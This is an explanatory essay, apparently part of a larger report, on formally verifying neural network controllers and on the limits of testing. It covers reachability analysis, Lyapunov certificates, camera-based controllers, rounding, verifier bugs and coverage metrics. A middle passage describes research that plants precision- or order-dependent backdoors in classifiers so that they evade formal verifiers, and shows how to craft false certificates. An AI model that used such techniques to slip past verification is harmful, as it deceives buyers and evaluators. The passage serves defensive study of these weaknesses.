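Random simulation would have missed many of these cases. For encounters in which the vertical separation changes, batches of 1.5 million simulations produced an average of 0.07 collisions each. In a hundred such batches, no colliding aircraft flew faster than 343 feet per second, but the backward search found a collision at 964 feet per second.

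When Bak and Tran restricted the aircraft's own speed to between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second, they proved there were no collisions. The proof took 32 minutes and covered 3.7 million cases, but it applies only to a system that rounds its inputs. A manufacturer could build the rounding into the product, which would then behave like a large lookup table, and the size of the networks would hardly matter. But every extra state variable multiplies the number of cases. These networks were an early prototype, so the collisions are not evidence about later versions of ACAS Xu.

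### Reachability analysis

*Reachability analysis* calculates, for each step, a set that contains every state the machine could be in. Let x be the state, f(x) the network's command and F the equations of motion, so that the next state is x′ = F(x, f(x)). From a starting set X₀, the tool builds sets X₁, X₂ and so on, such that

for every x in Xₜ: F(x, f(x)) is in Xₜ₊₁

If none of the sets up to step T overlaps the unsafe states, the machine is safe until step T. The proof is sound because the sets include every state the machine can reach. They may also include states it can't reach, so an overlap may be a false alarm.

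A machine with a single state variable shows how the sets can grow. Let x be its deviation from where it should be, and suppose

x′ = 1.2x + u

Without a command u, the deviation x grows by 20 percent per step. The engineers want u = −0.5x, which would make the next deviation x′ = 0.7x. They train a network to approximate this command, and a verifier proves that the network's error never exceeds 0.1.

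Suppose x starts between −1 and 1. A crude tool bounds the two terms separately, with 1.2x between −1.2 and 1.2 and u between −0.6 and 0.6, so x′ lies between −1.8 and 1.8. The limit grows to 3.16 and 5.47 over the next two steps, and to about 230 after ten steps. The real deviation does not grow like this, because the command counteracts it. A better tool keeps the connection between the command and the deviation by using the bounds −0.5x − 0.1 ≤ u ≤ −0.5x + 0.1. The limit on the deviation is then 0.8 after one step, 0.66 after two and about 0.35 after ten.

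Practical tools use linear bounds like these or more flexible shapes, but each step starts from the approximate result of the one before, so errors accumulate. Tools can reduce the error by splitting the starting set into smaller pieces, analysing several steps as one formula, or working backwards from the unsafe states as well as forwards, but each method takes more computing time.

### ARCH-COMP 2026

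The annual ARCH-COMP competition compares tools for this kind of analysis. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes how four tools did on 12 benchmarks with neural controllers, six of which are in the table. Not every tool attempted every benchmark.

| Machine and requirement | State variables | Hidden layers | Time covered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car keeps a safe distance when the car ahead brakes | 6 | 5 of 20 units | 5 s | Proved by four tools |
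| Unicycle-like vehicle reaches a goal | 4 | 1 of 500 units | 10 s | Proved by three tools |
| Aircraft avoids another by climbing or descending | 3, plus the last advice | 5 of 20 units, in nine networks | 10 s | Proved for two initial climb rates, refuted for two |
| Robot avoids an obstacle and reaches a goal | 4 | 2 of 64 units | 6 s | Proved by two tools |
| Drone reaches a set height and stays there | 12 | 3 of 64 units | 5 s | Proved by two tools, undecided by one |
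| Spacecraft keeps to a speed limit while docking | 4 | 2 of 256 units | 40 s | Undecided by two tools |

(The aircraft result assumes that the pilot always picks the middle of the permitted accelerations. If the pilot picks the worst, only one of the four climb rates is safe.)

Difficulty depends on more than the number of state variables. The drone has twelve, yet the tool CORA proved its property in 33 seconds and CROWN-Reach did so in 58 minutes. JuliaReach succeeded only after the starting range of six variables was reduced from ±0.4 to ±0.004. The docking spacecraft has only four state variables and simple equations, but nobody has proved its property. CORA's simulations look stable, but the reachable set it computes "explodes over time", much like the crude calculation above. Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the speed limit, which is a nonlinear function of the spacecraft's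 position.

Frequent commands also make proofs harder. In one benchmark, a cart balancing a pole needs a new command every 0.02 seconds, so ten seconds takes 500 steps. Only CORA completed the proof, and it first had to cut every starting range to 40 percent of its width.

Developers can make a network easier to verify by training it on whole sets of states rather than single points. CORA verified the robot controller trained this way in 2.3 seconds, compared with 412 seconds for the conventionally trained one.

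The networks in these benchmarks have at most a thousand units and five hidden layers, making them much smaller than the networks verifiers can handle in isolation. The 2026 tools proved and refuted essentially the same properties as in 2025, although some ran faster.

### Lyapunov and barrier functions

A reachability proof ends at the last step it covers. A *certificate* can cover unlimited time, and the verifier has to check only a single step, though it must do so for every state in a region. A *Lyapunov function* V is a certificate of stability. It gives each state a number, rather like an amount of energy. If the target state is 0, the conditions are:

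V(0) = 0

V(x) > 0 for every other x in the region

V(x′) < V(x) for every other x in the region

The region is usually the set of states in a chosen box where V is below some limit ρ. The verifier must also show that no single step from the region leaves the box. Because V can only fall, the machine then never leaves the region. Many proofs require V to fall by at least a fixed fraction at every step, which ensures the machine approaches the target.

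In the example, V(x) = x² works if the network's error is at most 0.1|x|, so that it shrinks along with the deviation:

|x′| ≤ 0.7|x| + 0.1|x| = 0.8|x|

Squaring this gives V(x′) ≤ 0.64V(x), so V falls by at least 36 percent per step and the deviation goes to zero.

If the only guarantee is that the error is at most 0.1 everywhere, the result is weaker:

|x′| ≤ 0.7|x| + 0.1

The right-hand side is smaller than |x| only when |x| is greater than 0.1/0.3, or about 0.33. The proof therefore shows only that the machine approaches a band extending about 0.33 on either side of the target. Even at the target, the network may give a command of 0.1 and push the machine away.

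*Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback* (Yang, Dai and colleagues, 2024) ensures that the network gives the correct command at the target by subtracting the network's output there from all its outputs and adding the correct command. *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) reports that two earlier methods handled this condition incorrectly, which made their guarantees of convergence unsound.

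A band around the target often remains unverified even when the command at the target is exactly right. Close to the target, V falls by so little per step that it is hard for a verifier to prove it falls at all. Ledesma Martin and Pauli (2026), in *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions*, therefore exclude a small neighbourhood of the target from the check. They accept that this can give only "practical stability", which means the machine ends up near the target but may not settle on it.

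For many machines it is enough to stay out of danger, and a *barrier function* B can prove that:

B(x) ≤ 0 for every starting state

B(x) > 0 for every unsafe state

if B(x) ≤ 0, then B(x′) ≤ 0

Suppose the example machine starts with a deviation of at most 1, and any larger deviation is unsafe. Then B(x) = x² − 1 meets all three conditions even with the constant error, because |x| ≤ 1 implies |x′| ≤ 0.8. (Engineers also use barrier functions to filter a controller's commands in operation.)

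### Training the controller and the certificate together

Nobody can guess a suitable V for a complicated machine, so researchers train V and the controller together. Yang and colleagues repeatedly search for states in which V fails to fall, and adjust both V and the controller to remove these counterexamples. When they find no more, they use the verifier α,β-CROWN to check the whole region.

Their hardest test was a drone that moves only in a vertical plane. In one version, the controller receives all six state variables. In the other, it must hold a constant height using six lidar beams, and a second network estimates the state from their readings. That version has eight variables, four for the drone's motion and four for the errors in the estimates. Each network has just two layers of 8 units.

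*Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses the verifier's bounds during training so that the finished networks are easier to verify. Li and colleagues work in continuous time, which avoids treating motion as a series of discrete steps but makes the conditions harder to check.

| Study | Machine | State variables | Result | Verification time |
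|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | Drone in a plane | 6 | Stability proved | 1.1 hours |
| Yang and colleagues | Drone in a plane, with lidar | 8 | Stability proved | 8.9 hours |
| Shi and colleagues | Drone in a plane | 6 | Stability proved for a region 16 times as large | 49 seconds |
| Shi and colleagues | Drone in a plane, with lidar | 8 | Stability proved for a region 164 times as large | 0.8 hours |
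| Li and colleagues | Cart balancing a pole | 4 | Convergence to a small region proved | 21 hours |
| Li and colleagues | Drone in a plane | 6 | Proved only that it stays within a region | 58 hours |
| Li and colleagues | Drone in three dimensions | 12 | No proof; over a million simulated flights all converged | – |

The regions are smaller than the improvement factors suggest. Those that Shi and colleagues certified fill about 1 percent of the volume of the box of states they studied for the six-variable drone, and about 0.1 percent for the drone with lidar. A controller can satisfy the Lyapunov conditions trivially if its region shrinks to almost nothing, so their training method favors large regions.

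Reachability tools at ARCH-COMP have handled a drone with twelve state variables, but only for five seconds from a small set of starting states. The certificates in these studies cover unlimited time, but so far only for systems with at most eight variables. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that systems with too many variables may present fundamental obstacles.

The verifier can also check the wrong problem. Yang and colleagues found that an earlier study had meant to exclude states in which every variable was close to zero, but its code excluded any state in which at least one variable was close to zero. The verifier had therefore checked a much smaller region than the published one. After the original researchers corrected the code, they could no longer train a controller that passed. An evaluator would need to examine how the developers set up the problem as well as the verifier's result.

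### Controllers that use a camera

If the controller f uses a camera, its command depends on an image, which the equations of motion do not describe. Researchers therefore train another network, an image generator g, to replace the camera in the analysis. It turns the state x and a few extra numbers z, which represent variation in things like lighting, into an image g(x, z). The command is then f(g(x, z)), which depends on a handful of numbers instead of thousands of pixels, so the usual tools can analyse it.

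*Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (2021) applied this idea to an aircraft taxiing along a runway, and later studies have built on it. The aircraft's state consists of its distance from the centreline and its heading error. A network estimates both from a wing camera's images, and a simple formula sets the steering. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) describes the benchmark in detail. The aircraft must stay on the runway while travelling at 5 metres per second for 16 seconds, starting up to 10 metres from the centreline and up to 10 degrees off course. The researchers divided these starting states into 128 × 128 cells.

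This proof is several steps removed from a real runway. The training images came from a flight simulator, and *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (2024) reduced them from 200 × 360 pixels in colour to 8 × 16 in grey. The researchers then trained a generator on the images, but it was too hard to analyse, so they replaced it with a smaller network that imitated it.

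For the result to carry over to the real aircraft, the following would have to be true:

for every state x, every image the camera could take there equals g(x, z) for some permitted z

Taken literally, this is false. The generator for the taxiing aircraft has only two extra numbers to vary, too few to reproduce every pattern of noise in 128 pixels. The argument then works only if the differences are too small to matter, which nobody has proved. The proof therefore depends almost entirely on the quality of the generator.

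Akinwande and colleagues make the assumption easier to examine. The extra numbers in their generator stand for physical quantities, so a proof covers a stated range of conditions. In earlier generators these numbers had no definite meaning, so nobody could tell which conditions a proof covered. The new generator also reproduces unseen simulator images more accurately.

They tested their verification method on emergency braking, with a car that must stop before it reaches an obstacle. The state is the distance, up to 60 metres, and the speed, up to 30 metres per second. The camera supplies images of 32 × 32 pixels, the controller acts 20 times a second, and the analysis covers 11.9 seconds. They split the starting states into 10,000 cells:

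| Image generator | Proved safe | Failure found | Undecided | Computing time on graphics processors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier one, grey images | 6,536 | 3,464 | 0 | 1,043 hours |
| New one, colour images | 4,677 | 3,498 | 1,825 | 550 hours |

The controller probably did not cause most of the failures. In this model the car can decelerate at no more than 7.93 metres per second squared, so from about 32 percent of the starting states it would hit the obstacle even with full braking.

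The complete result is for the earlier image generator, which is less faithful than the new one. On a scale where 1 means that two images have the same structure, the earlier generator scored 0.449 against real simulator images, and the new one scored 0.823 in colour. The perception network involves a similar trade-off. For the colour test, Akinwande and colleagues replaced the original network with a simpler one. In ten hours of computing they could verify 120 cells with the simpler network and only 10 with the original. But the original estimated distances more than twice as accurately, so a developer who wanted a proof would have a reason to choose the less accurate network.

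### The model and the real machine

Even without a camera, the engineers have to get the equations right. Suppose the machine in the worked example really follows x′ = ax + u, where a may differ from 1.2. If the network's error is at most 0.1|x|, the certificate remains valid for 1.2 ≤ a < 1.4. If a is 1.5 and the network errs by that much in the wrong direction, the deviation grows by 10 percent per step.

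Small modelling choices can also change the result. In one ARCH-COMP benchmark, a controller must bring a pendulum into a given range of angles within half a second and keep it there. Three tools modelled the controller as updating its command every 0.05 seconds and proved the property. The fourth tool, immrax, analysed the same pendulum and network but can only model a controller that acts continuously, and it found a violation.

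Some models of the machine are learned. Ladner and colleagues include a stability benchmark that replaces the drone's equations of motion with a small neural network to make the problem easier for verifiers. A proof then applies to that network's approximation of the drone. *Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* (2026) derives the controller itself from data about the machine. A solver confirmed the Lyapunov conditions for a controller that holds an iron ball at a set height, but only in a numerical evaluation.

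*Learned Lyapunov Shielding for Adaptive Control* (2026) describes earlier work that carries a guarantee over from a learned model to the true machine with *Lipschitz bounds*. Such a bound limits how quickly a function can change between nearby states:

|F(x) − F(y)| ≤ L|x − y|

If the model agrees with measurements at many states, and neither the model nor the machine can change much between those states, the model is nearly right everywhere. The proof must then show that the Lyapunov function falls by more than the remaining error could raise it. But L, the limit on how sharply the real machine's behaviour can change from one state to another, is an assumption too. No finite set of measurements can rule out a sudden change between two of them, such as a tyre losing its grip.

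Engineers can instead allow for error in the equations and prove the property for every machine within that allowance. Adding an unknown disturbance of up to 0.05 per step to the network's constant error of 0.1 widens the example machine's band around the target from 0.33 to 0.15/0.3 = 0.5. A larger allowance covers more real conditions but makes the proof harder. Published allowances can be tiny, such as the error of 0.0001 in the vehicle's acceleration in ARCH-COMP's unicycle benchmark.

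The proofs for seL4 also assume that the hardware behaves as modelled, but chip makers design processors to match a specification, while physical conditions such as an icy road are not designed to match the equations that describe them. The informal link at class A1 was between the specification and the code, whereas in a closed-loop proof the verifier checks the trained weights too, and the informal link is between the equations and the machine. Only measurements of the real machine can show whether it stays within the allowance.

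## Does a proof about the trained network cover the deployed and updated system?

A proof about a trained network covers the deployed one only if the deployed program does the arithmetic that the verifier assumed. Engineers can arrange this for a small controller, but most verifiers do not check it. The proof also stops applying when anyone retrains the network, although a computer can often redo the proof in minutes.

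### Control of the weights

Class A1 allowed an informal argument that the code matched the design, but it had strict rules about which code was running. The Department of Defense required vendors to be able to rebuild the TCB from its source code and to protect the master copy against unauthorised changes.

*Framework for Certification of AI-Based Systems* (Gariel, Shimanuki et al., 2023) identifies what a developer of aircraft software would have to control for a neural network. Four things determine how a frozen network responds to an input: the training code, the initial weights, the training data and the code that runs the finished network. The data needs the most attention because it keeps changing. Developers add images of conditions the network handles badly, fix wrong labels and remove images from cameras they no longer use. They therefore need to record each version of the dataset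 in enough detail to reconstruct it.

Even with complete records, retraining does not reliably reproduce a network. Cordeiro and colleagues cite a study in which repeating the same training run on different platforms changed the accuracy by 2.9 percent. The master copy therefore has to be the weight file itself, and any proof has to be about that file. A customer can easily confirm that two files are identical, but identical weights can give different outputs on different computers.

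### Rounding errors

Most verifiers treat a network's numbers as real numbers with unlimited digits. Computers normally use *floating-point* numbers, which keep a fixed number of significant digits, and round the result of each operation. The common 32-bit format cannot represent 16,777,217 and rounds it to 16,777,216, so in that format

(16,777,216 + 1) − 16,777,216 = 0

(16,777,216 − 16,777,216) + 1 = 1

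In the 64-bit format both answers are 1. A sum can therefore depend on the precision and the order of operations. A network computes thousands of long sums, and the ONNX file format does not record their order. Cordeiro and colleagues explain that parallel processors can change the order, and that some software chooses a different algorithm depending on the workload or merges layers to save time.

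*Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (Jia and Rinard, 2020) showed that these differences can invalidate a proof. Jia and Rinard trained two image classifiers and darkened test images until a verifier could only just certify them. They used the verifier to find the permitted change that brought the network closest to a mistake, then added tiny random changes to try to make the running network err. This succeeded in 82 of 320 cases, which covered 64 images on each of five implementations of the network's arithmetic. Of the 82 successes, 32 were on an implementation that used a fast algorithm with larger rounding errors.

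Jia and Rinard also built a network to exploit a second verifier, CROWN. In real arithmetic, one unit's weighted sum never exceeds zero, so the unit always outputs 0, which is below a rival class's fixed score of 0.0000001. CROWN proved this correctly. On a computer, rounding can lift the unit's output above 0.0000001 and change the predicted class, and they found inputs that did so on all five implementations.

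Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, built networks with a *backdoor*, a hidden behaviour that appears only under conditions the attacker has chosen, in this case how the computer does the arithmetic. They gave a handwritten-digit classifier a unit that computes a sum like the one above, so the unit's output depends on the precision in use. The network was 98.11 percent accurate at one precision and 0.11 percent at the other. Another network's backdoor depended on the order of the additions. With the same software and graphics processor, that network was 0.11 percent accurate when it processed one image at a time and 98.11 percent when it processed ten.

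In tests of eight verifiers in ten configurations, every configuration missed both the precision backdoor and a backdoor that depended on a rare order of additions. None of the eight deployments tested triggered the second backdoor.

These networks were designed to fail, so they do not show how often rounding matters in ordinary ones. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, examined both kinds. He attacked a certifier that other researchers had formally verified. It certifies an image if

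m > L × ε

where m is the winning class's lead over each rival, ε is the largest permitted change to the image, and L bounds how fast the lead can shrink as the image changes. On three normally trained networks, he found no ordinary image with a false certificate at the usual values of ε. False certificates did exist, but only for artificially constructed images and changes of about two millionths or less.

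He then added one million to every unit in the last hidden layer of the digit classifier and cancelled the effect in the next layer. This makes almost no difference in exact arithmetic, but the large numbers cause large rounding errors. The network's accuracy fell from 98.40 to 98.33 percent, and the certifier still approved 9,549 of 10,000 images. At least 24 of those certificates were false. For a similar network that classifies photographs, at least 7.9 percent were false.

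Rounding therefore poses little risk to an honest developer. If a closed-loop proof already allows the network an error of 0.1, a few millionths more will hardly matter. But a buyer who vets a stranger's network using a proof that assumes exact real-number arithmetic could approve a network with a backdoor. The Orange Book's upper classes were meant for buyers who could not assume that software was free of malicious code.

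### Repairs for rounding and quantisation

One repair is to add a bound r on the effect of rounding to the condition:

m > L × ε + r

The bound must hold for every image in the region, not just the one being certified. Murray compared his version of this check with DeepPoly, an older verifier that can also account for rounding. The table gives the percentage of test images that the network labelled correctly and the tool certified. The two tools use regions of different shapes, so the comparison that matters is within each tool. (The 32-bit figures for DeepPoly are generous, because they leave out some of its rounding.)

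| Images | Murray, real numbers | Murray, 32-bit | DeepPoly, real numbers | DeepPoly, 32-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 95.40 | 95.31 | 97.09 | 96.73 |
| Clothing | 79.54 | 79.08 | 49.43 | 17.49 |
| Photographs | 35.95 | 27.52 | 41.26 | 3.00 |

Neither tool lost any certificates at 64-bit precision. An ACAS Xu network is small enough to run in 64 bits, so doing that may be the simplest repair for such a controller.

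Murray's bound assumes standard rounding and does not cover chips that combine several operations into one. Szász and colleagues note that a verifier can give a valid answer if the deployed system always uses the same known order of operations and precision and the verifier matches both exactly, though they propose no complete fix. Change control would then have to cover the processor, the software library and even the number of inputs processed together.

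Another option is to analyse the program that runs the network instead of an idealised function. *SoftSign*, which some networks use in place of ReLU, never decreases in real arithmetic, but *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) graphs a 32-bit version that sometimes does. A proof in real arithmetic that raising an input never lowers the output might therefore not hold for the code. Tools that verify ordinary programs could in principle catch this, but Cordeiro and colleagues report that neural network code is often too large for these tools to handle well.

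*Quantisation* changes a network much more than rounding does. Developers replace the network's weights with small integers, usually of 8 bits, so that it runs faster and uses less memory. For example, the braking unit with force max(0, −0.1 × gap + 0.5 × closing speed + 1) always applies a force of at least 1 when the gap is at most 20 metres and closing at 4 metres per second or more. If weights must be multiples of 0.125, −0.1 becomes −0.125. At a gap of 20 and a closing speed of 4, the force is then −2.5 + 2 + 1 = 0.5, so the rule no longer holds. Real quantisation is finer than this, but the errors accumulate over many units.

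The developer should therefore quantise the network first and then verify the result. Integer addition gives the same answer in any order, as long as the numbers stay within range, so a proof about the quantised network can match its deployed behaviour exactly. However, verifying integer networks requires different methods from those in the leading tools. Jia and Rinard recommended quantisation as a repair in their original study, but noted that researchers had studied quantised networks much less than real-valued ones.

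### Errors in the verifier

A verifier is also a complicated program and can contain mistakes. In the 2023 competition, the verifier Marabou reported every property in a set of vision-transformer problems as proved. The organisers later found that the result was wrong because of how Marabou used an external solver. No other tool had found a counterexample, so comparing the tools' answers could not reveal the error.

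*SoundnessBench* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024) tests verifiers for such errors. It contains 26 networks trained to give wrong answers at 206 chosen points and right answers nearby, so that the usual quick searches would miss the wrong ones. Any verifier that claims a proof for one of these cases must be mistaken. The test exposed bugs in Marabou, NeuralSAT and the leading tool, α,β-CROWN.

In the 2026 competition, Ladner and colleagues recorded at least one incorrect result or missing counterexample for eight of the 13 tools. α,β-CROWN had one, NeuralSAT 94 and Agate 955. These counts include errors other than false proofs. Agate's developer, for example, blamed a late bug in the code that writes out counterexamples. The organisers also tightened a rule on rounding. In earlier years they had accepted counterexamples that only nearly met the conditions, so one tool could prove a property,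 another could refute it, and both could get credit.

Verifying an entire verifier is close to infeasible, according to *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025), because mature verifiers are large libraries that run on several platforms. Instead, the verifier can write out its proof for a much simpler program to check.

For example, the network y = h₁ − h₂ split into two cases. When x₁ ≥ x₂, the output is 2x₂, so a counterexample would need 2x₂ < 0. But the input range requires −x₂ ≤ 0. Adding the first inequality to twice the second gives 0 < 0, which is impossible. The multipliers 1 and 2 are the proof for this case. The *Farkas lemma* guarantees that suitable multipliers exist whenever a set of linear inequalities has no solution. The checker only has to multiply, add, and confirm that the list of cases is complete.

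Marabou can produce proofs of this kind, but its original checker used floating-point arithmetic. *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra* (2024) describes a replacement with exact arithmetic and a formally verified core, which make it more reliable but slower. *PICID* (2025) reports that this replacement is the only formally verified checker for such proofs and that it lacks basic optimisations, which limits it to small networks. PICID writes proofs in a format that an existing general-purpose checker can read. The best method in *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) shortened proofs by 37 to 82 percent on average and cut checking time by 30 to 88 percent.

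*Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) extends the idea to verifiers that first simplify the network. The proof then needs one part about the simplified network and another showing that the simplified network's possible outputs include all those of the original.

Checked proofs would fit aviation's rules for software tools. A tool needs *qualification*, meaning evidence that it is fit for its task, if it replaces a step in the development process and nobody checks its output. The standard for tool qualification, DO-330, has five levels. The strictest covers tools that could introduce an error into the most critical flight software, and the two most lenient cover tools that could only fail to detect an error. A network verifier would normally fall into one of those two. If a separate program checks every proof, the developer could reasonably concentrate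 on qualifying that program.

### Proofs written with AI

Labour was the main obstacle to verifying code in the 1980s, and AI can now do much of this work. Murray used Claude Code and ChatGPT to develop the proofs behind his rounding check in Rocq, a program that checks that each step of a proof follows from earlier ones. He directed the work and audited the definitions, the axioms and the statements of the main theorems. Because Rocq checked the steps, the result does not depend on whether a language model reasons reliably.

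Proofs that take less work make it more realistic to verify the ordinary software around a network, such as the code that converts measurements into inputs, the routines that do the arithmetic, and the proof checker. They would also weaken the case against code proofs of the kind planned for class A2. But the certifier Murray ran is a separate Python program without a proof, so the link between his theory and his code is informal, as such links were at A1.

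AI also writes verifiers. One of them, Vibecheck, had no recorded errors in the 2026 competition, but SoundnessBench revealed bugs in other tools with good records. If Vibecheck produced checkable proofs, it would not matter to a buyer whether a person or an AI had written it.

Writing proofs faster does not supply a missing specification. The certifier that Murray attacked already had a correct formal proof, but the proof was about networks that compute with real numbers. Faster proof writing would have produced the same theorem sooner, and somebody would still have had to notice that it described a different network from the deployed one. Faster proofs also don't help with a pedestrian detector until somebody has specified what it must detect.

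### Updates and retraining

The Orange Book programme handled updated products through the Rating Maintenance Phase (RAMP). The government's *TCSEC Criteria Concepts FAQ* explains that a product's maintainers managed its changes and analysed their effect on security. The vendor, rather than an evaluation team, had to show that the new version still deserved its rating. This saved time, but it depended on people being able to explain what each change did.

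Nobody can do that for a retrained network, because every weight may have changed. Even a small adjustment can break a proved property. If retraining changes the braking unit's weight for the gap from −0.1 to −0.11, the lowest force in the earlier example falls from 1 to 0.8.

When the weights change, the developer can run the verifier again on the same properties. For networks as small as those of ACAS Xu, this takes at most a couple of minutes per property. In this respect a small neural controller is easier to recertify than an A1 system, whose proofs needed specialists. Closed-loop proofs take longer. A Lyapunov function that worked for the old controller may not work for the new one, so the developer may have to train another function and spend hours verifying it.

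If the change is small, the old proof can sometimes be reused. *Differential verification* finds a bound d on how much the outputs of the old and new networks can differ over a whole region of inputs. If the old output was always at least c + d in that region, the new one is at least c. Suppose the braking rule requires a force of only 0.9, and retraining changes the weight for the gap from −0.1 to −0.102. Over gaps of up to 20 metres, the force changes by at most 0.002 × 20 = 0.04. The old force was at least 1, so the new one is at least 0.96, which still satisfies the rule. Murray notes that existing methods of this kind assume real arithmetic, so rounding needs separate treatment.

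Developers normally treat each retrained and frozen version as a new product. Under a *predetermined change plan*, the developer states in advance what may change, which checks a new version must pass and what happens if it fails. The regulator then approves the plan instead of every update. The US Food and Drug Administration accepts such plans for medical devices.

Formal properties suit these plans because a verifier can check every version against the same ones. But a retrained network could satisfy them all and still behave worse in situations they don't cover, so a plan based only on the ten original ACAS Xu properties would be weak.

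A network that learns in operation does not fit any of these arrangements. Its weights change between inspections, so the machine acts on commands from a network that nobody has verified, which is why Gariel and colleagues exclude such learning from their framework. RAMP requires someone to analyse a change before customers receive it, and a change plan requires a finished version to check. Trusted distribution also fails, because two cars that learn on different roads will soon have different weights and neither will match the master copy. A car could hold back each update until an onboard verifier had approved it, but it would then be running a series of frozen networks, each with its own proof.

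## How much assurance can testing and documentation give?

Developers can test and document a neural network as easily as any other program, so the Orange Book's lower classes look easier to apply to learned components than A1. But a test result supports weaker conclusions about a network than about conventional code, because evaluators also read conventional code. Statistical testing works equally well for both because it doesn't depend on reading the code. It can show that failures are rare, but not that they are as rare as aviation requires.

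### From one tested input to the next

Suppose a programmer writes ordinary code that brakes if the gap is under 20 metres and closing at more than 4 metres per second, and otherwise does nothing. A reviewer can see that the program treats its inputs in only two ways. Testing each branch, plus a few values at the limits, then confirms that the running program does what the reviewer read. A test at a gap of 10 metres is also evidence about 11 metres, because the same line of code handles both.

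Tests would support much less if reviewers could not also read the code. *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) pointed out that nobody can assume continuity even in conventional software, where failures come from particular, non-obvious combinations of events. A network's learned behavior is not written in lines that a reviewer could read. The output of a ReLU network does change continuously, but it can change so steeply that a tiny alteration to an image gives it a different label.

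Testers of conventional software use *structural coverage* to find code that their tests have missed. Statement coverage is the share of program statements that at least one test has run. A stricter criterion, MC/DC, requires tests showing that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks* (2022) traces the first neural version to the testing tool DeepXplore, whose developers proposed *neuron coverage* as the counterpart of statement coverage. Neuron coverage is the share of units whose output exceeds a threshold in at least one test.

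Full neuron coverage is easy to reach. Suppose the small network with h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂) and h₂ = max(0, x₁ − x₂), whose output must never be negative, had learned y = h₁ − 2h₂. The input x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0.5 activates both units and gives y = 0.5, so one test achieves 100 percent coverage and passes, but the input x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0 gives −1, which violates the requirement. Bezzecchi and colleagues confirm that one test case can also fully cover a real network. *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019) cites experiments in which 25 random inputs came close to 100 percent coverage, and notes that testers can still find new failures after reaching 100 percent.

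Researchers have proposed many finer criteria. Some divide each unit's range of outputs into sections and count the sections that tests reach. A useful criterion should give higher scores to test sets that expose more faults. *Revisiting Deep Neural Network Test Coverage from the Test Effectiveness Perspective* (2020) checked a neural version of MC/DC on 200 sets of 1,000 images. Coverage had a correlation of −0.54 with the share of *adversarial* inputs, which are altered slightly to cause errors. *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (2021) tried seven criteria in 210 configurations and concluded that coverage is not a good indicator of fault detection. A later survey, *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025), reports no significant correlation between coverage of the units' outputs and errors on natural inputs either.

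One leading criterion, Neural Coverage, measures how widely the units' outputs vary. In *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026) show that adding tests can lower the score. If a unit outputs 10 and −10 in two tests, the variance is 100, but two more tests that produce 5 and −5 reduce it to 62.5. The criterion's developers proposed ignoring any test that lowers the score, but the result then depends on the order of the tests, by up to 10.42 percent in Kim and colleagues' experiments. The score also has no maximum, so testers cannot use it to decide when to stop.

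Coverage is more useful for guiding a search. In *fuzzing*, a program repeatedly alters test inputs, for example by adding fog or blur to an image, and uses coverage to choose what to alter next. *FuzzInsight* (Vekariya, Faghih and Pretschner, 2026) compared seven criteria in 84 set-ups on four collections of images. Retraining on the images that caused errors raised accuracy on unseen altered images by 77.53 percentage points on average, and lowered it on the original test images by only 0.37 points. These gains were similar across the criteria, but the time required ranged from about two hours to more than two days.

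Developers can fix many errors by retraining on altered images. But the unseen images used to check the result had the same kinds of alteration as the retraining images, and the choice of coverage criterion made little difference. A high coverage score is therefore weak grounds for a certificate.

### Failure rates and test time

Testers can also treat each test as a trial in a statistical experiment, without looking inside the component. Let p be the probability of failure per trial. If the trials are independent, the probability of n trials without a failure is

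(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ exp(−np)

where exp(x) means e to the power x. This falls below 5 percent when np exceeds 3. After n trials without a failure, testers can therefore state with 95 percent confidence that p is at most about 3/n. The table applies this to hours of operation.

| Claimed limit on failures per hour | Failure-free hours needed | One machine | 1,000 machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4 months | 3 hours |
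| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 34 years | 12 days |
| 1 in 10 million | 30 million | 3,400 years | 3.4 years |
| 1 in 1 billion | 3 billion | 340,000 years | 340 years |

The last row is the figure people most often quote for catastrophic failures in civil airliners. Littlewood and Strigini considered it a reasonable requirement. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a one in ten chance of such a failure over 30 years.

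*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) examines a requirement ten times as strict, which allows a one in a billion chance of failure during a ten-hour flight. A system that just met it would run for 1.14 million years on average before failing. To keep the risks of accepting a bad system and rejecting a good one low enough, testers would have to wait for three failures, which would take 342 years even with 10,000 copies running at once.

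They also tried *reliability growth models*, which extrapolate from how the failure rate falls as developers remove bugs. For one experimental program, the model predicted that the developers would have to remove 23 bugs and the last would take about 340,000 years to appear. The bugs that cause frequent failures show up early, so each later one takes longer to find and matters less.

Systems that receive inputs infrequently are much easier to test. Butler and Finelli calculated that if a component receives one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected test time drops to 16 days. A neural controller gives commands many times a second, so its testing can't be shortened this way.

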